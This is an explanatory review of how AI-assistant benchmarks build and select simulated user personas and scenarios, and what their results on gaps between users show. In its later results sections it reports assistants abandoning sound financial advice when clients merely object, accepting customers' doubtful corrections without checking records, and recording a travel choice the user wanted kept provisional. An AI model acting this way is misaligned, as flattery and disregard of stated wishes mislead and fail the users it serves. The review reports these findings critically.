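| Volunteers | 355 | People who filled in the MatrAIx questionnaire |
| Total | 999,847 | |

Nearly a third of these personas are based on people notable enough to have a Wikipedia article, and one in nine on a respondent to a survey of programmers. Li and colleagues call these records "human-grounded", but caution that the label describes a record's origin and does not guarantee that every field is correct. For the biographies and reviews, a language model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) extracted the attributes and left a field blank if the text did not support a value. The General Social Survey records draw on only 18 survey variables, so nearly all of their 1,290 fields are blank. A model playing one of these people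 has to make up the rest.

The 355 volunteers are the only people who answered the MatrAIx questionnaire themselves, and 272 of them answered every item. They came through social media posts and university mailing lists, and nobody verified their answers. The team doesn't know how many came through each channel or how likely different people were to respond, so it doesn't weight the group or present it as a sample of any population.

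The team chose the 400,000 synthetic records to bring the whole release closer to published figures for the world's population by age bracket, region, gender identity and urban or rural home. The number of synthetic records needed for each value is its target number in the whole release minus the number of human-grounded records that already have that value, and the result can be negative. The United States and Canada have a little under 5 per cent of the world's people, so a matched release of a million records should contain fewer than 50,000 from those countries, but the General Social Survey alone supplies 63,532. If those records state a region, no choice of synthetic records can bring North America down to its true share. The team lists such impossible targets in the release's audit file.

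Li and colleagues describe the result as a "best-effort match" to four marginal distributions and do not claim to represent the joint distribution of all 1,290 attributes. The release could have the right number of people over 65 and the right number in Africa even if its personas in Africa had the age structure of Europe. It also has far too many programmers, which the calibration does not correct because occupation is not one of the four attributes.

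### Four smaller benchmarks

Four other benchmarks appeal to population statistics. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant notices needs that a user implies but does not state. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it learns a customer's tastes from past orders and chats. *ComPASS* (Huang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests a companion assistant's emotional and practical support. *PersonaLens* (Zhao, Vania and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an assistant adapts to the user in everyday tasks such as booking a restaurant.

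| Benchmark | Stated reason for the design | Population | What the designers matched | What a language model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harfi and colleagues, ProactBench | A realistic population without exposing real people | US residents | Age, sex, education, occupation and location, through a statistical model | Scenarios and messages |
| Chen and colleagues, VitaBench 2.0 | Realism and variety, without a language model's biases and inventions | Users of Chinese apps for food delivery, shopping and travel | Shares of age, sex, region and occupation, reported singly | Past orders and chats, which people then revised |
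| Huang and colleagues, ComPASS | Realism, and less influence from the model's own biases | The world for age, the United States for identities | Age singly; age and education jointly, but only to exclude impossible pairs | Personality, background, preferences, situations and messages |
| Zhao and colleagues, PersonaLens | Realism and diversity | 1,500 PRISM participants from 75 countries | Attributes such as age, gender and ethnicity, taken from participants | Preferences, interests, past interactions and circumstances |

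ComPASS shows how easily a set of personas can fail to match any real population. Huang and colleagues draw ages from United Nations figures for the world, up to a maximum of 85, then give each user a fictitious American identity and an occupation from O\*NET, a US database of jobs. The median age is about 31 worldwide and 39 in the United States, so the simulated Americans will tend to be too young. Drawing from a list of job titles also makes astronomers as common as cashiers unless the designer weights the draw by employment. The rules for education only excluded values that were impossible for a user's age, and technical-school graduates became the largest educational group in the test set, which they are not in the United States.

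The designs also differ in how they combine attributes. PersonaLens has an advantage if each profile keeps one participant's answers together, because every combination of age, ethnicity, religion and country then belongs to a real person. ProactBench uses Nemotron-Personas-USA, a set of synthetic profiles from NVIDIA, which a statistical model generates from distributions derived from the US census. In VitaBench 2.0, people wrote each profile by hand, so the combinations reflect their judgment. In ComPASS, GPT-4.1 wrote most of the profile, and reviewers had to revise 43 of the 100 test users. They were looking for mismatched demographics, messages that left out important facts, and situations that did not fit the intended emotion. Each user has 15 situations, and a fault in just one could have been enough to require a revision, but the figure still suggests that automatic checks miss many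 problems. The reviewers did not check the 400 users in the training set.

#### From a matched source to a small sample

A source that matches population statistics helps only if later selection preserves each group's share. Harfi and colleagues took the first 50 Nemotron profiles in file order and had a model (GPT-5.4 by default) invent scenarios for them. They dropped scenarios that were repetitive or that the assistant could not have handled, and kept 25, five for each of five areas of life. These came from 19 of the 50 people, so the 198 published dialogues use only 19 personas. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 19 would have a 38 per cent chance of missing a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population.

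The census also has no data on most of what these people talk about. Only 46 of the 198 dialogues are about work. The other 152 are about sport, the arts, travel or food, and a census does not record people's tastes in those.

Zhao and colleagues also reduced their sample, from 1,500 profiles to 50, but they chose the 50 at random, so their results still roughly estimate the average for the full set. VitaBench 2.0 has 56 users, three of whom are 50 or older. If that proportion is right for a delivery app, the average score may be sound, but three users are too few to support a claim about older customers.

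#### Matching and variety pull apart

Some designers match one attribute to the population and spread out another. In ComPASS, every simulated user is labelled high, medium or low on each of the "Big Five" personality traits, a standard set in psychology that includes extraversion and conscientiousness. To encourage variety, Huang and colleagues allow at most two "medium" labels per user, so the benchmark leaves out people who are average on three or more traits, although many real people are.

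Zhao and colleagues say that the demographics of PersonaLens mirror the real-world population. For preferences, however, they measure how evenly the users spread over the options. Their score is the entropy of the distribution divided by its highest possible value, so it reaches 1 when every option is equally popular. A high score is good evidence of coverage, but if most real travellers want a window seat, a representative set should score low on that question. They explain the uneven results, including a strong preference for window seats, as true to life, so it is hard to see which result would have counted against the personas.

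### Residents and users

The people who use an AI assistant are not a representative sample of the residents a census counts. A Pew Research Center survey in early 2025 found that 34 per cent of US adults had used ChatGPT, including 58 per cent of those under 30 and 10 per cent of those aged 65 or over. People aged 65 or over are about 22 per cent of US adults, so they would have made up only 6 or 7 per cent of those who had used ChatGPT. A persona set matched to the census by age would have given them more than three times that share. The gap may well have narrowed since then.

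People also differ in how often they use an assistant. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which drew on OpenAI's own records, found that users under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults. To estimate the success rate of an average conversation, a developer should therefore weight personas by how much each kind of person uses the product, which would reduce the share of older users even further. The mix of users also changes quickly. The same study found that early users were disproportionately male and that this gap had narrowed dramatically by mid-2025. A profile of an assistant's users may therefore be out of date after a year, while a census can stay roughly accurate for several.

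Of the four smaller benchmarks, only VitaBench 2.0 takes the users of a type of product as its population. Chen and colleagues, several of whom work at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, made 62.5 per cent of their simulated users women and 62.5 per cent people in their twenties. They say that the mix follows statistics from real applications, but their analysis of the profiles gives no outside figures for comparison. This population is still a better choice than a census for testing a delivery assistant, though it would be a poor choice for an assistant that helps people claim their pensions.

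For a product that already exists, the best source is usually the developer's own customer records. For a new product, the developer has to guess who will use it, and could report the average under two or three plausible mixes of users to show how much the result depends on the guess.

### Behaviour that population statistics leave out

Matching demographic shares cannot correct an error that is equally large in every group. Suppose an assistant succeeds with 90 per cent of people who describe their problem fully and 60 per cent of people who leave out something important. Suppose also that half of real customers in every age group and region leave something important out. The true success rate is then 75 per cent. If the simulated users all describe their problems fully, the measured rate will be 90 per cent, whatever their ages and regions.

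The benchmarks mostly use fixed rules to set how much simulated users disclose at once and how long their messages are. In ProactBench, the simulated user reveals at most one main detail per message, because the test would be too easy if all the clues arrived together. As a result, no demographic attribute affects how much users disclose at once. Harfi and colleagues give each simulated user one of 24 communication styles, adapted from a psychological questionnaire. Users with terse styles write 5 to 25 words and those with chatty styles write 40 to 100, so nobody is supposed to write a message of 30 words. The designers assign styles separately from the profiles and vary them for each scenario, so the benchmark cannot reproduce any tendency of older or less educated people to write in a certain way.

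Neither PersonaLens nor ComPASS can represent a customer who gives up after a second bad answer, even if the simulated users match real customers in age and country. In PersonaLens, a conversation ends when the simulated user considers the task complete or when it reaches a limit of 20 turns, or 30 for tasks that span several services, so a user who is tired of the assistant cannot leave early. In ComPASS, each exchange is a single message and a reply, with at most a positive or negative rating afterwards, so there is no conversation to abandon.

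Li and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in MatrAIx. They test whether simulated users express the traits in their profiles, but they state that their experiments do not show that personas withhold information, object or give up as people do. They suggest checking this by comparing simulated messages with matched logs of real conversations. That would directly test how closely simulated users behave like people, and it would be worth doing before adding more attributes to the existing 1,290.

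### The designers' replies

Designers have reasonable answers to some of these objections. Harfi and colleagues say they chose synthetic profiles over scraped ones because publishing real people's details would risk identifying them. Removing names is often not enough. MatrAIx leaves out names and contact details, but a well-known person's career, home region and education could still identify them. A company could not responsibly publish its customers' conversations just to make a benchmark more realistic, but it can privately compare a synthetic set with its own customer totals and publish the difference.

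Reproducibility is also a benefit. MatrAIx stores the random seed and the chosen personas for every test, and ProactBench fixes its dialogues in advance, so another team can put a new assistant through the same conversations. Batzner and colleagues found that persona research often falls short on reproducibility. Of the 63 papers, 44 linked to a code repository, but some repositories contained only a few example personas. However, any fixed set of personas is equally repeatable whether or not it resembles a population, so repeatability is a good reason to publish the set but gives little reason to trust its average.

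The best argument for using population statistics is that they produce believable individuals, so engineers don't spend a week on a failure that would affect only customers who could not exist. Harfi and colleagues claim little more than this for their own benchmark. They call it a probe of one capability and note that its personas come from a single source in American English, although norms about unsolicited advice differ between cultures.

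Making simulated users believable can remove real variety. Zhao and colleagues have a language model write musical preferences that fit each user's age and cultural background. This prevents some odd profiles but invites stereotypes, because a 70-year-old who loves techno looks like an error. An automatic check for contradictions flagged 11 profiles, but reviewers decided that real people can have such tastes and left the profiles unchanged.

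## Personas and scenarios chosen for coverage or relevance

The 70-year-old who loves techno would be a useful persona in a test meant to find an assistant's failures, even if few such people exist. Suppose that one patient in 200 takes a blood thinner that makes a common painkiller dangerous, and that an assistant recommends the painkiller to all patients who take it. A random sample of 100 patients would probably include none of them. The failure lowers the true success rate by only half a percentage point, but it could do more harm than all the assistant's other mistakes together. A designer who includes one patient taking each class of medicine would probably find the failure.

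Designers who choose personas this way can't tell from the results how common a failure is. Since they aren't copying a population, they also need another rule for deciding whom to include. Some spread their personas as widely as they can over a range of attitudes or backgrounds, while others vary a few traits that they expect to matter for the task.

### Evolving a program that spreads personas out

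When asked for varied people, a language model tends to write personas that give similar, agreeable answers. Paglieri and colleagues therefore published a method in February 2026 that improves the program that writes the personas instead of the personas themselves.

Gemini 2.5 Pro first writes a questionnaire from a short description, such as elderly residents of a Japanese village in 2010. It chooses two or three axes (here community cohesion, adoption of technology and adherence to tradition) and writes statements to agree or disagree with. The program then creates 25 personas by setting each one's position on every axis and expanding these notes into full descriptions. Gemma 3 27B plays each persona and responds to the statements one at a time, with its memory cleared between statements. Averaging a persona's responses for each axis gives its position in a space of two or three dimensions.

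AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving code by trial and selection, scores each program by how well its points spread out. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rewrites the successful programs, and the cycle repeats 500 times. Most of the best programs used a mathematical rule to scatter personas over the axes instead of letting the language model choose their positions. They also described how a person thinks and decides, while the original program had described childhood memories.

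To measure coverage, Paglieri and colleagues place 10,000 random points in the space and count the share within a certain distance of at least one persona. They set this distance so that an almost perfectly even set of the same size would cover at least 99 per cent. On ten questionnaires not used in the evolution, the best program covered 82 per cent with 25 personas and 59 per cent with 100. The permitted distance shrinks as the number of personas grows, so scores are comparable only between sets of equal size, and the lower score does not mean that the larger set was less varied. A sample of 100 census-based Nemotron profiles covered 31 per cent.

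Five other measures guard against sets that score well only on coverage or volume. For example, a few extreme personas can enclose a large volume but leave its middle empty, so one measure is the size of the largest empty region. Another, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much the density of the personas differs from an even spread, and is zero when the two are identical.

#### Comparison with human answers

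A set of personas can cover the space its designers defined without resembling real people. Paglieri and colleagues checked for this with the Big Five personality questionnaire, which they had not used to score programs during the evolution. They compared 100 personas from each method with 1,000 people who had taken the test online.

| Source of the personas | Personas within the human range | Human range covered | KL divergence from human answers |
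|---|---|---|---|
| Best evolved program | 98.0% | 62.9% | 0.99 |
| Program that Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote for diversity | 100% | 54.1% | 2.16 |
| Nemotron profiles | 100% | 51.5% | 3.00 |
| A name and nothing else | 100% | 28.1% | 5.03 |

The figure of 98 per cent is easy to reach. Personas with only a name scored 100 per cent because their answers clustered in the middle of the human range. The best synthetic set covered 62.9 per cent of that range, roughly two-thirds of the 91.1 per cent covered by a separate group of real people, measured by the same method.

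Surprisingly, a method built for coverage also matched the human density better than profiles based on US statistics. Paglieri and colleagues attribute this to language models' tendency to give average answers, which deliberately steering them away from the average partly corrects. That is plausible, since Gemma also played the Nemotron personas and may have made their answers more average. But people who take personality tests online are not a random sample of humanity, and a questionnaire measures what people report about themselves, which may differ from how they treat an assistant that has made a mistake.

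#### Do spread-out personas find more problems?

Two product tests address this more directly. In one, 25 personas reacted to a food-delivery app that charged $140 a week for a fixed meal plan. In the other, they reacted to an AI system's plan for moving to London. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote and played the personas, and a judge model extracted their complaints. Paglieri and colleagues pooled the complaints from all methods into one list and calculated the share each method had found.

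The evolved program found 77 per cent of the delivery problems and 79 per cent of the relocation problems. The Nemotron profiles found 71 and 54 per cent, and their low relocation score probably reflects the use of American profiles for a London move. Some of the evolved personas raised problems that a designer could easily overlook, such as a week of meals that will not fit in a shared fridge, or a rental deposit due before the first salary arrives.

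This is the study's best evidence that coverage helps find failures, but it is limited. The list contains only what simulated people complained about, and nobody checked it against the complaints of real customers. The advantage over the program that Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote was also small. It was 3 points for delivery, which is within the margin of error, and 5 points for relocation, a little under two standard errors. Anyone who asks a strong model to write a program for varied personas may get much of the benefit.

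### Giving up realistic combinations

In PersonaFactory (November 2026), Doan and colleagues deliberately draw each persona's occupation independently of region, although the two are linked in reality. In early versions, Swiss personas were most often watchmakers or software engineers, and those from Eastern Europe and Asia worked in farming too often. The finished bank has 743,010 personas, drawn from 575 occupations and 599 sub-regions of 177 countries. That is about two personas on average for each of the 344,425 possible pairs of occupation and sub-region.

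Drawing country and occupation independently makes comparisons easier. If nearly all Swiss personas were engineers, a developer could not tell whether an assistant did well with them because of their country or their technical skill. The persona bank can also include Swiss care workers, who are far more common in reality than watchmakers.

The bank doesn't reflect how occupations vary by place. Most workers in Ethiopia farm and very few in Switzerland do, but independent draws give both countries about the same share of farmers. An average over the whole bank therefore doesn't describe any actual population. A developer could reweight the personas, but only with figures on how many people in each region hold each occupation.

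Doan and colleagues also restored some stereotypes at other steps. They match each persona's digital fluency to the occupation's sector, and a repair step raises fluency that looks too low for a technical job. The resulting bank is therefore unlikely to include an engineer who can't use his own phone, although a coverage test should include such rare users. A judge model, MiniMax-M2.5, also scores whether the occupation is plausible in its location. It flagged only 0.2 per cent of profiles for more than trivial stereotyping, but the original problem was in the proportions. Because the judge reads one profile at a time, it could approve every profile in a bank full of Swiss watchmakers.

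The personas are all between 18 and 80, because the team considers it unethical to simulate minors. This is reasonable, but OpenAI allows people to use ChatGPT from the age of 13, and testing a homework assistant only with these personas would leave out many of its users. The gap matters less for the bank's main purpose, which is to restyle users' messages in training data.

### Choosing differences that matter for the task

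A wide range of backgrounds is of little use if most of the differences never affect the conversation. Deng and colleagues justify the small persona panels in PersonaChatBench with trait activation theory, which the psychologists Robert Tett and Hal Guterman tested in 2000. According to the theory, people express a trait when the situation gives them a relevant cue. A sociable person and a shy one may fill in a tax form the same way but behave differently at a party.

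The health panel, for example, has five personas, each rated high or low on five attributes: medical familiarity, initial trust, concern for privacy, patience and willingness to volunteer information. Two pairs of personas differ only in initial trust, so the designers can examine that attribute separately. The patient's age, sex, household and medical history do not change with the persona. The panel therefore varies how patients ask for help, and a stable score across the five personas is not evidence that the assistant performs equally well for patients of different ages.

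The finance panel combines relevance with coverage. Six personas appear with every question, and a language model writes five more for each question using a scheme of 20 attributes. A program then checks that any two of the five differ on at least four behavioural attributes and are at opposite extremes on at least two.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) built *PersonaCUABench* to test assistants that operate a web browser. They used research on people to choose demographic attributes, citing studies of how age, education and income predict technology use and how time pressure affects decisions. From these attributes they built four groups, with one persona per group in each of 11 domains, such as travel and health.

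| Group | Age | Education | Household income | Work | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 25–54 | Master's degree | $100,000–200,000 | Senior or above | Moderate |
| Senior | 65–84 | Secondary school | $25,000–50,000 | Retired | None |
| Young | 18–34 | Some college | Under $25,000 | Student or entry level | Moderate |
| Practical | 25–54 | Bachelor's degree | $50,000–100,000 | Middle manager | Deadline |

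The research supports including these attributes, but not tying them together in these four combinations. No group includes retired people with a master's degree or anyone aged 55 to 64. If an assistant serves the senior group badly, the cause could be age, schooling, income or something else in the profile. The studies also concern real people, and a language model playing a 70-year-old may not differ from one playing a 30-year-old in the ways that real people of those ages differ. Li and colleagues warn that differences in performance "should not be generalized to real populations".

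Designers who choose attributes by relevance can also overlook one that matters. *What Persona Are We Missing?* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) looks for persona attributes that are relevant to a particular dialogue but absent from the profile. For example, if a profile gives a traveller's age, job and favourite food but no budget, the model playing her has to invent one when the assistant offers two hotels. It may invent much the same budget for every traveller, even in a set with 50 different occupations. The five health attributes in PersonaChatBench similarly leave out how well the patient speaks the doctor's language.

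A pilot test can show which of the chosen attributes matter. For customer service, Deng and colleagues kept eight personas that had either changed how often the assistant completed the task or had an important need that the assistant did not meet. A pilot helps designers discard irrelevant personas, but it cannot identify attributes that nobody thought to test.

### Why the number of personas can mislead

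The number of personas in a benchmark is often different from the number of users its assistant serves. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney et al., 2026) tests whether an assistant can watch a website and act when something happens, such as the arrival of a certain e-mail. Its 100 personas, each with a name, biography and interests, populate ten simulated websites with messages, posts and calendar entries, but the assistant always works for the same one, Chris Taylor, a 29-year-old product associate in San Francisco. The other 99 make his inbox more realistic but are not users the assistant serves, so the benchmark has a sample size of one for any claim about different users.

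*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has only four user profiles (a developer, a grandmother, a student and a researcher), but the assistant serves all of them, so in this respect they provide more variety than SentinelBench's hundred. The assistant operates a simulated Android phone and has to work out what a request such as "order lunch for me" means for each person. It sees a log of the person's past actions but not the profile, which GPT-4o uses to play the user.

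| Benchmark | Personas | Users whom the assistant serves | Tasks that each user brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelBench | 100 | 1 | All 100 |
| KnowU-Bench | 4 | 4 | All types of proactive task, some types of personalised task |
| PersonaCUABench | 44 | 44 | The 3 to 14 tasks in one domain |
| PersonaChatBench, health | 5 | 5 | All 200 |
| PersonaChatBench, finance | 491 | 491 | All 97 for six of them, one each for the other 485 |

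The last column affects which comparisons are fair. In April 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that the model Seed 2.0 Pro scored 71 per cent with the researcher and 49 per cent with the grandmother. All four people face the same situations in the proactive tasks, where the assistant must decide whether to act without being asked, but some personalised tasks exist for only one, two or three of them. So the gap may be partly because the grandmother's tasks are harder. She is also the only older person in the benchmark.

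In PersonaCUABench, every task has one persona from each of the four groups, so the groups can be compared fairly. Two seniors from different domains can't be, because they never attempt the same task. Having every persona attempt every task would take 3,256 conversations per assistant instead of 296.

Personas with different profiles don't necessarily behave differently. *PersonaEval* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which uses simulated users to test surveys, chatbots and web applications, measures the diversity of personas by clustering the text of their profiles. Two profiles can fall into different clusters because one person gardens and the other sails, yet produce identical messages to a bank. Paglieri and colleagues measure the personas' answers, which are closer to behaviour. They also had personas respond to a distracted driver who had badly damaged their car. Nearly all the personas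 from simpler methods stayed polite and cooperative, while those from the evolved programs also expressed frustration.

### Which scenarios designers keep

Designers can also choose scenarios for coverage. In 80 of SentinelBench's tasks, the awaited event happens at a random time between 10 seconds and 10 minutes after the start, with every moment equally likely. Maldaner and colleagues split these roughly evenly between tasks that require only watching and tasks that require action along the way. In the other 20, the event never happens. This design is a good way to catch assistants that check too rarely or announce success too early. But someone waiting for a suitable job advertisement may wait for weeks, so the average score is weak evidence of how well an assistant handles typical requests.

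Maldaner and colleagues also removed ambiguity. In one task, the user wanted to hear about failures of a site's payment system, and some otherwise unrelated messages mentioned errors on its checkout page. It was unclear whether these counted, so they replaced the messages. This makes marking fairer, but it also removes a situation in which users might want different things, since a nervous shop owner would probably want to hear about the checkout errors and a busy one might not.

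#### Tasks that leave room for preferences

PersonaCUABench's designers did the opposite and looked for tasks that leave room for users to want different things. They considered 94 of the 312 tasks in two existing benchmarks and kept 74. Only two of the 20 they dropped were pure navigation tasks with no room for preferences. Most of the others involved websites that blocked the assistant or did not load. The choice of the 94 candidates therefore shaped the benchmark more than the final filter.

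A low score is harder to interpret when a task leaves room for preferences, because the benchmark measures completion against the original instruction, which the assistant never sees when a persona makes the request. In one task, the original instruction is to send a job offer to a freelancer, but the senior persona wants to confirm a fixed price first. An assistant that stops to ask serves her well but fails the task. Completion can therefore fall because the assistant handled a user's request badly or because the user requested something else. The scores also can't show how much the user's identity matters across all tasks, including simple ones such as opening a page, where everyone wants the same result.

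#### Tasks selected for differences between users

For some domains of PersonaChatBench, Deng and colleagues selected tasks by their results. In finance, they started with 361 questions and ran 17,196 conversations in three rounds, with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra as the assistants. After the first round, they kept 176 questions on which the scores for the best- and worst-served clients were far apart for both assistants, usually by at least 30 points out of 100. Two more rounds tested whether the differences recurred, and 99 questions passed. The researchers then dropped two on which every persona had received the same near-perfect score.

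Of the 176 questions that had seemed to depend on the user, 77 (44 per cent) failed the repeat test, so any gap between personas that rests on one round of conversations may be due to chance. The result also casts some doubt on the coding tasks, which were selected more loosely. Of the 100 programming problems, 54 qualified because a persona and a neutral user got different results in at least one trial run, and some of those differences were probably luck.

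Selecting tasks this way is sensible for studying how users affect an assistant, because a question that everyone gets right can't show any difference between users. But it makes those differences larger than they would be on ordinary tasks. Deng and colleagues say this about the finance questions, and they caution that the coding results don't show how often such differences occur in the benchmark the problems came from. A claim that an assistant is stable across users would be conservative if it were based on these tasks, but an estimate of the typical gap between users would be too high.

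#### Comparison with recorded use

None of these selection rules is designed to reproduce what people ask assistants to do. In a study of ChatGPT use with data up to mid-2025, Chatterji and colleagues found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80 per cent of conversations. Only about 4 per cent of messages concerned programming, and more than 70 per cent were unrelated to work.

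PersonaChatBench's average task score gives equal weight to health, coding, mathematics, finance and customer service, so programming counts for 20 per cent, about five times its share of ChatGPT messages. The programming problems are hard puzzles with automatic tests, and the mathematics comes largely from competitions. No domain covers writing or editing, which are among the most common uses of ChatGPT. A developer who wanted to make a claim about a population of users would have to reweight the domains and add the missing ones. The right weights also depend on the product, since users of a coding tool ask about code far more often than ChatGPT users do. ChatGPT messages are a particularly poor guide for PersonaCUABench, because people may give different jobs to an assistant that can spend their money and send their e-mails.

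Doan and colleagues come closest to recorded use, because many of PersonaFactory's conversations start from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They keep the original request and rewrite it in a persona's style. One version uses a persona with the same language and, where possible, a matching location or background. The other draws a persona at random from the whole bank, so a Danish student's question might be rewritten in the style of a Brazilian dentist. Random matching keeps the real requests but removes any link between who people are and what they ask for.

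## Experiments that give the same task to different simulated users

Two studies from October 2026 measure how much an assistant's performance on the same task depends on the simulated user. In PersonaChatBench, the average gap between the best- and worst-served users is between 2 and 9 points out of 100, depending on the domain. In PersonaCUABench, task completion falls by more than a third when a persona makes the request. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the studies compare personas against different baselines, and much of the fall in PersonaCUABench probably comes from rewording the request rather than from who the user is.

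### Gaps between users in PersonaChatBench

Deng and colleagues tested 20 models as assistants on 806 tasks in six domains. GPT-6 Luna played most of the simulated users and did most of the grading. In five domains, the assistant answers the opening question once, and every simulated user for that task continues from the same question and answer. Later differences can therefore come only from the follow-up messages and from chance. In the sixth, mathematics, each simulated student writes its own opening message. As a baseline, every task also has a neutral user that knows the facts of the case but has no persona.

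The benchmark scores task success separately from whether the assistant met the needs the user expressed. The comparison of task success leaves out travel, where the assistant must record a choice to get full marks even though some simulated travellers want to put it off.

| Domain | Tasks | Gap between best- and worst-served users, average of 20 models | A large gap for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
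| Health | 200 | 7.02 | 11.58 (GPT-6 Sol) |
| Coding | 100 | 8.14 | 17.00 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |
| Mathematics | 205 | 1.57 | 8.04 (Grok 4.6) |
| Finance | 97 | 3.09 | 7.59 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Customer service | 132 | 8.98 | 22.73 (GPT-6 Astra) |

Deng and colleagues singled out the gaps in the last column because they were large, so they are weak evidence about a typical assistant. Some may be mostly due to chance. The 95 per cent interval for Grok's gap in mathematics runs from −0.77 to 16.85, which includes zero. GPT-5.5's gap of 17 points between two students on olympiad proofs is a difference of only five proofs out of 29.

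The customer-service gap is harder to dismiss. GPT-6 Astra completed 125 of the 132 cases with a customer who doubts himself and 95 with one who asks for reasons, a gap of about 23 points. A single assistant's result for one type of customer has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. By a rough calculation from that margin, the largest gap among eight types of customer and 20 assistants would be about 12 points even if the type made no difference. Astra's gap is nearly twice that, though it is probably exaggerated because it was chosen for being the largest.

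In coding, most of the average gap comes from one persona. The assistants' programs passed all the tests in 88.5 per cent of conversations with the neutral user, and the rates for four of the six personas were within about a point of that. The lowest rate, 81.4 per cent, was with a professional who wants detailed reasoning, documentation, modular code and explicit types. In one conversation, Claude Fable 5.1 restructured its program at this user's request and left an argument out of a function call, so the program failed. In another, the same persona challenged the reasoning behind a solution, and the assistant found a counting error and fixed it. In these tests, requests for changes hurt more often than they helped.

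### Patients who volunteer information

In health, the assistant plays a doctor and the simulated user plays a patient or caregiver. On average, a case has 27 facts that the patient can reveal, such as symptoms and test results, and 13 points that the consultation should cover. The task score is the share of those points that the consultation covers.

The assistants scored 58.1 on average with a trusting, medically informed patient who volunteers information, 55.9 with a neutral patient, and 51.0 with a private, hurried patient who knows little about medicine. On identical cases, the gap between the forthcoming and private patients was 7.08 points (95 per cent interval 6.37 to 7.80), and all 20 assistants scored higher with the forthcoming one. The forthcoming patient also revealed more of the available facts, by 16 percentage points.

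Part of this gap comes from the scoring. The assistant can get credit for information the patient volunteers without being asked, so a talkative patient can raise the score even if the assistant does nothing differently. But the assistants also differed in how well they made up for a reticent patient. MiniMax M3, which had the highest health score overall, scored only about 2 points lower with the private patient than with the forthcoming one. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had the lowest scores overall, lost more than 11 points. This is useful evidence for a transfer claim, because an assistant that asks for whatever it needs should depend less on how much an untested user volunteers.

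The result doesn't identify which trait matters most, because the forthcoming and private patients differ in every attribute of the health panel except initial trust. In the two pairs of personas that differ only in trust, scores were about 0.2 points apart. That suggests trust alone matters little for this score, although the simulated patients may not have shown much distrust.

### Conversations that end too early or too late

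The customer-service results depend on how conversations end. The 14 assistants that Deng and colleagues analysed in detail made the wrong decision in 8.3 per cent of conversations with the neutral customer and in 7.7 to 11.5 per cent with the others. However, the share of conversations that failed only because of a wrong ending rose from 1.3 per cent with the neutral customer to 9.0 per cent with the customer who wants reasons and 7.7 per cent with the one who gives up early.

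The customer who gives up early says "never mind" after a refusal, before the assistant has taken a phone number and passed the case to a manager. On the 34 cases where the policy requires those steps, the completion rate was 47.7 per cent with this customer, compared with 71.6 per cent with the neutral customer. On the other main types of case, the two customers' rates were within 2 percentage points of each other.

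The customer who wants reasons leads assistants to make the opposite mistake. After the assistant has approved the request, this customer asks why the problem happened. Many assistants reply that they can't see the cause and hand the case to a manager, although the policy tells them to close it. On 41 cases that called for approval, assistants did this in 31 per cent of conversations with this customer and 4 per cent with the neutral one.

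Both effects depend on the mix of tasks. If no case had required a manager, the customer who gives up early would have made almost no difference, and a developer might have concluded that the assistant handles impatient people well. A finding that the assistant performs stably on one set of tasks may therefore not hold on another, even with the same personas.

Averaging over tasks can also hide differences between users, because an assistant can have nearly equal averages for every persona while serving them very differently on individual questions. In the runs that Deng and colleagues used to select the finance questions, the best- and worst-served clients on a typical question were 22 to 24 points apart, against about 5 points between repeated runs with the same client. The questions were chosen for their large gaps, which exaggerates this figure. In the final test, the gap in average scores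 over all 97 questions was only 3.09 points, probably in part because different clients did best on different questions and the differences cancelled out.

The finance scores also don't reliably show which client got the best advice. Conversations with personas scored about 2 points higher than those with the neutral client, mainly because they lasted longer. The neutral client left after the first reply in 60 per cent of conversations, and the personas in 7 per cent. Under most of the scoring criteria, a conversation gets credit if any reply covers a point, so longer conversations have more chances to get it.

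Persistent clients could also talk the assistant out of good advice. With the two shared personas that question the answer, assistants lost 14.9 per cent of the credit their first reply had earned on criteria concerning the final recommendation, compared with 5.9 per cent with the other four. In one hedging case, 17 assistants first gave the answer experts preferred, but 16 of them withdrew it after the client objected without offering new facts.

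### Completed tasks and unmet needs

Self-doubting customers had the highest completion rate in customer service, at 78.7 per cent, but the lowest score for needs, at 37.1 out of 100. This persona is therefore the best or worst served depending on which score a developer reports. These customers wanted the assistant to check a doubtful fact against the company's records, but it usually accepted their correction and carried on.

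The other domains have similar conflicts. In coding, 43.8 per cent of the conversations that produced a correct program and were scored for needs left at least one need partly or wholly unmet. In mathematics, all 20 assistants were better at giving a demonstration to students who asked for one than at giving a hint to students who wanted to try the next step themselves. The average scores were 86.6 for demonstrations and 75.3 for hints.

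In one travel task, the user wanted to keep their choice of rental car provisional. Gemini 3.7 Flash recorded the choice anyway, which earned full marks for completing the task and none for meeting the user's needs. Kimi K3 asked for confirmation first and got full marks for both, so the two goals were compatible in this case.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average for task success and came fifth for needs, while GPT-6 Astra was first for needs and third for tasks. The needs ranking is less reliable, partly because Astra's coding score for needs comes from only 24 of 600 planned conversations. The rest had no usable score. The main judge, GPT-6 Luna, is also an OpenAI model, as are the top four models in the needs ranking. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that, in the finance results, they can't separate the effect of conversation length from a possible bias in the judge towards its own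 model family.

### The fall in PersonaCUABench

In PersonaCUABench, Li and colleagues tested nine models as assistants that operate a web browser. Of the 74 tasks, 38 involve finding information on live websites, and the other 36 involve doing something on a copy of a website, such as booking a stay. Each assistant attempted every task five times, once with the original instruction and once for each of four personas, which makes 3,330 runs.

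GPT-5.6 Terra played all 44 personas. For each one, it received a profile and the original instruction, then rewrote the instruction in that persona's words. The assistant saw only the rewritten request but could ask up to five questions. Completion is the share of the original requirements the assistant met for information tasks, and pass or fail for action tasks.

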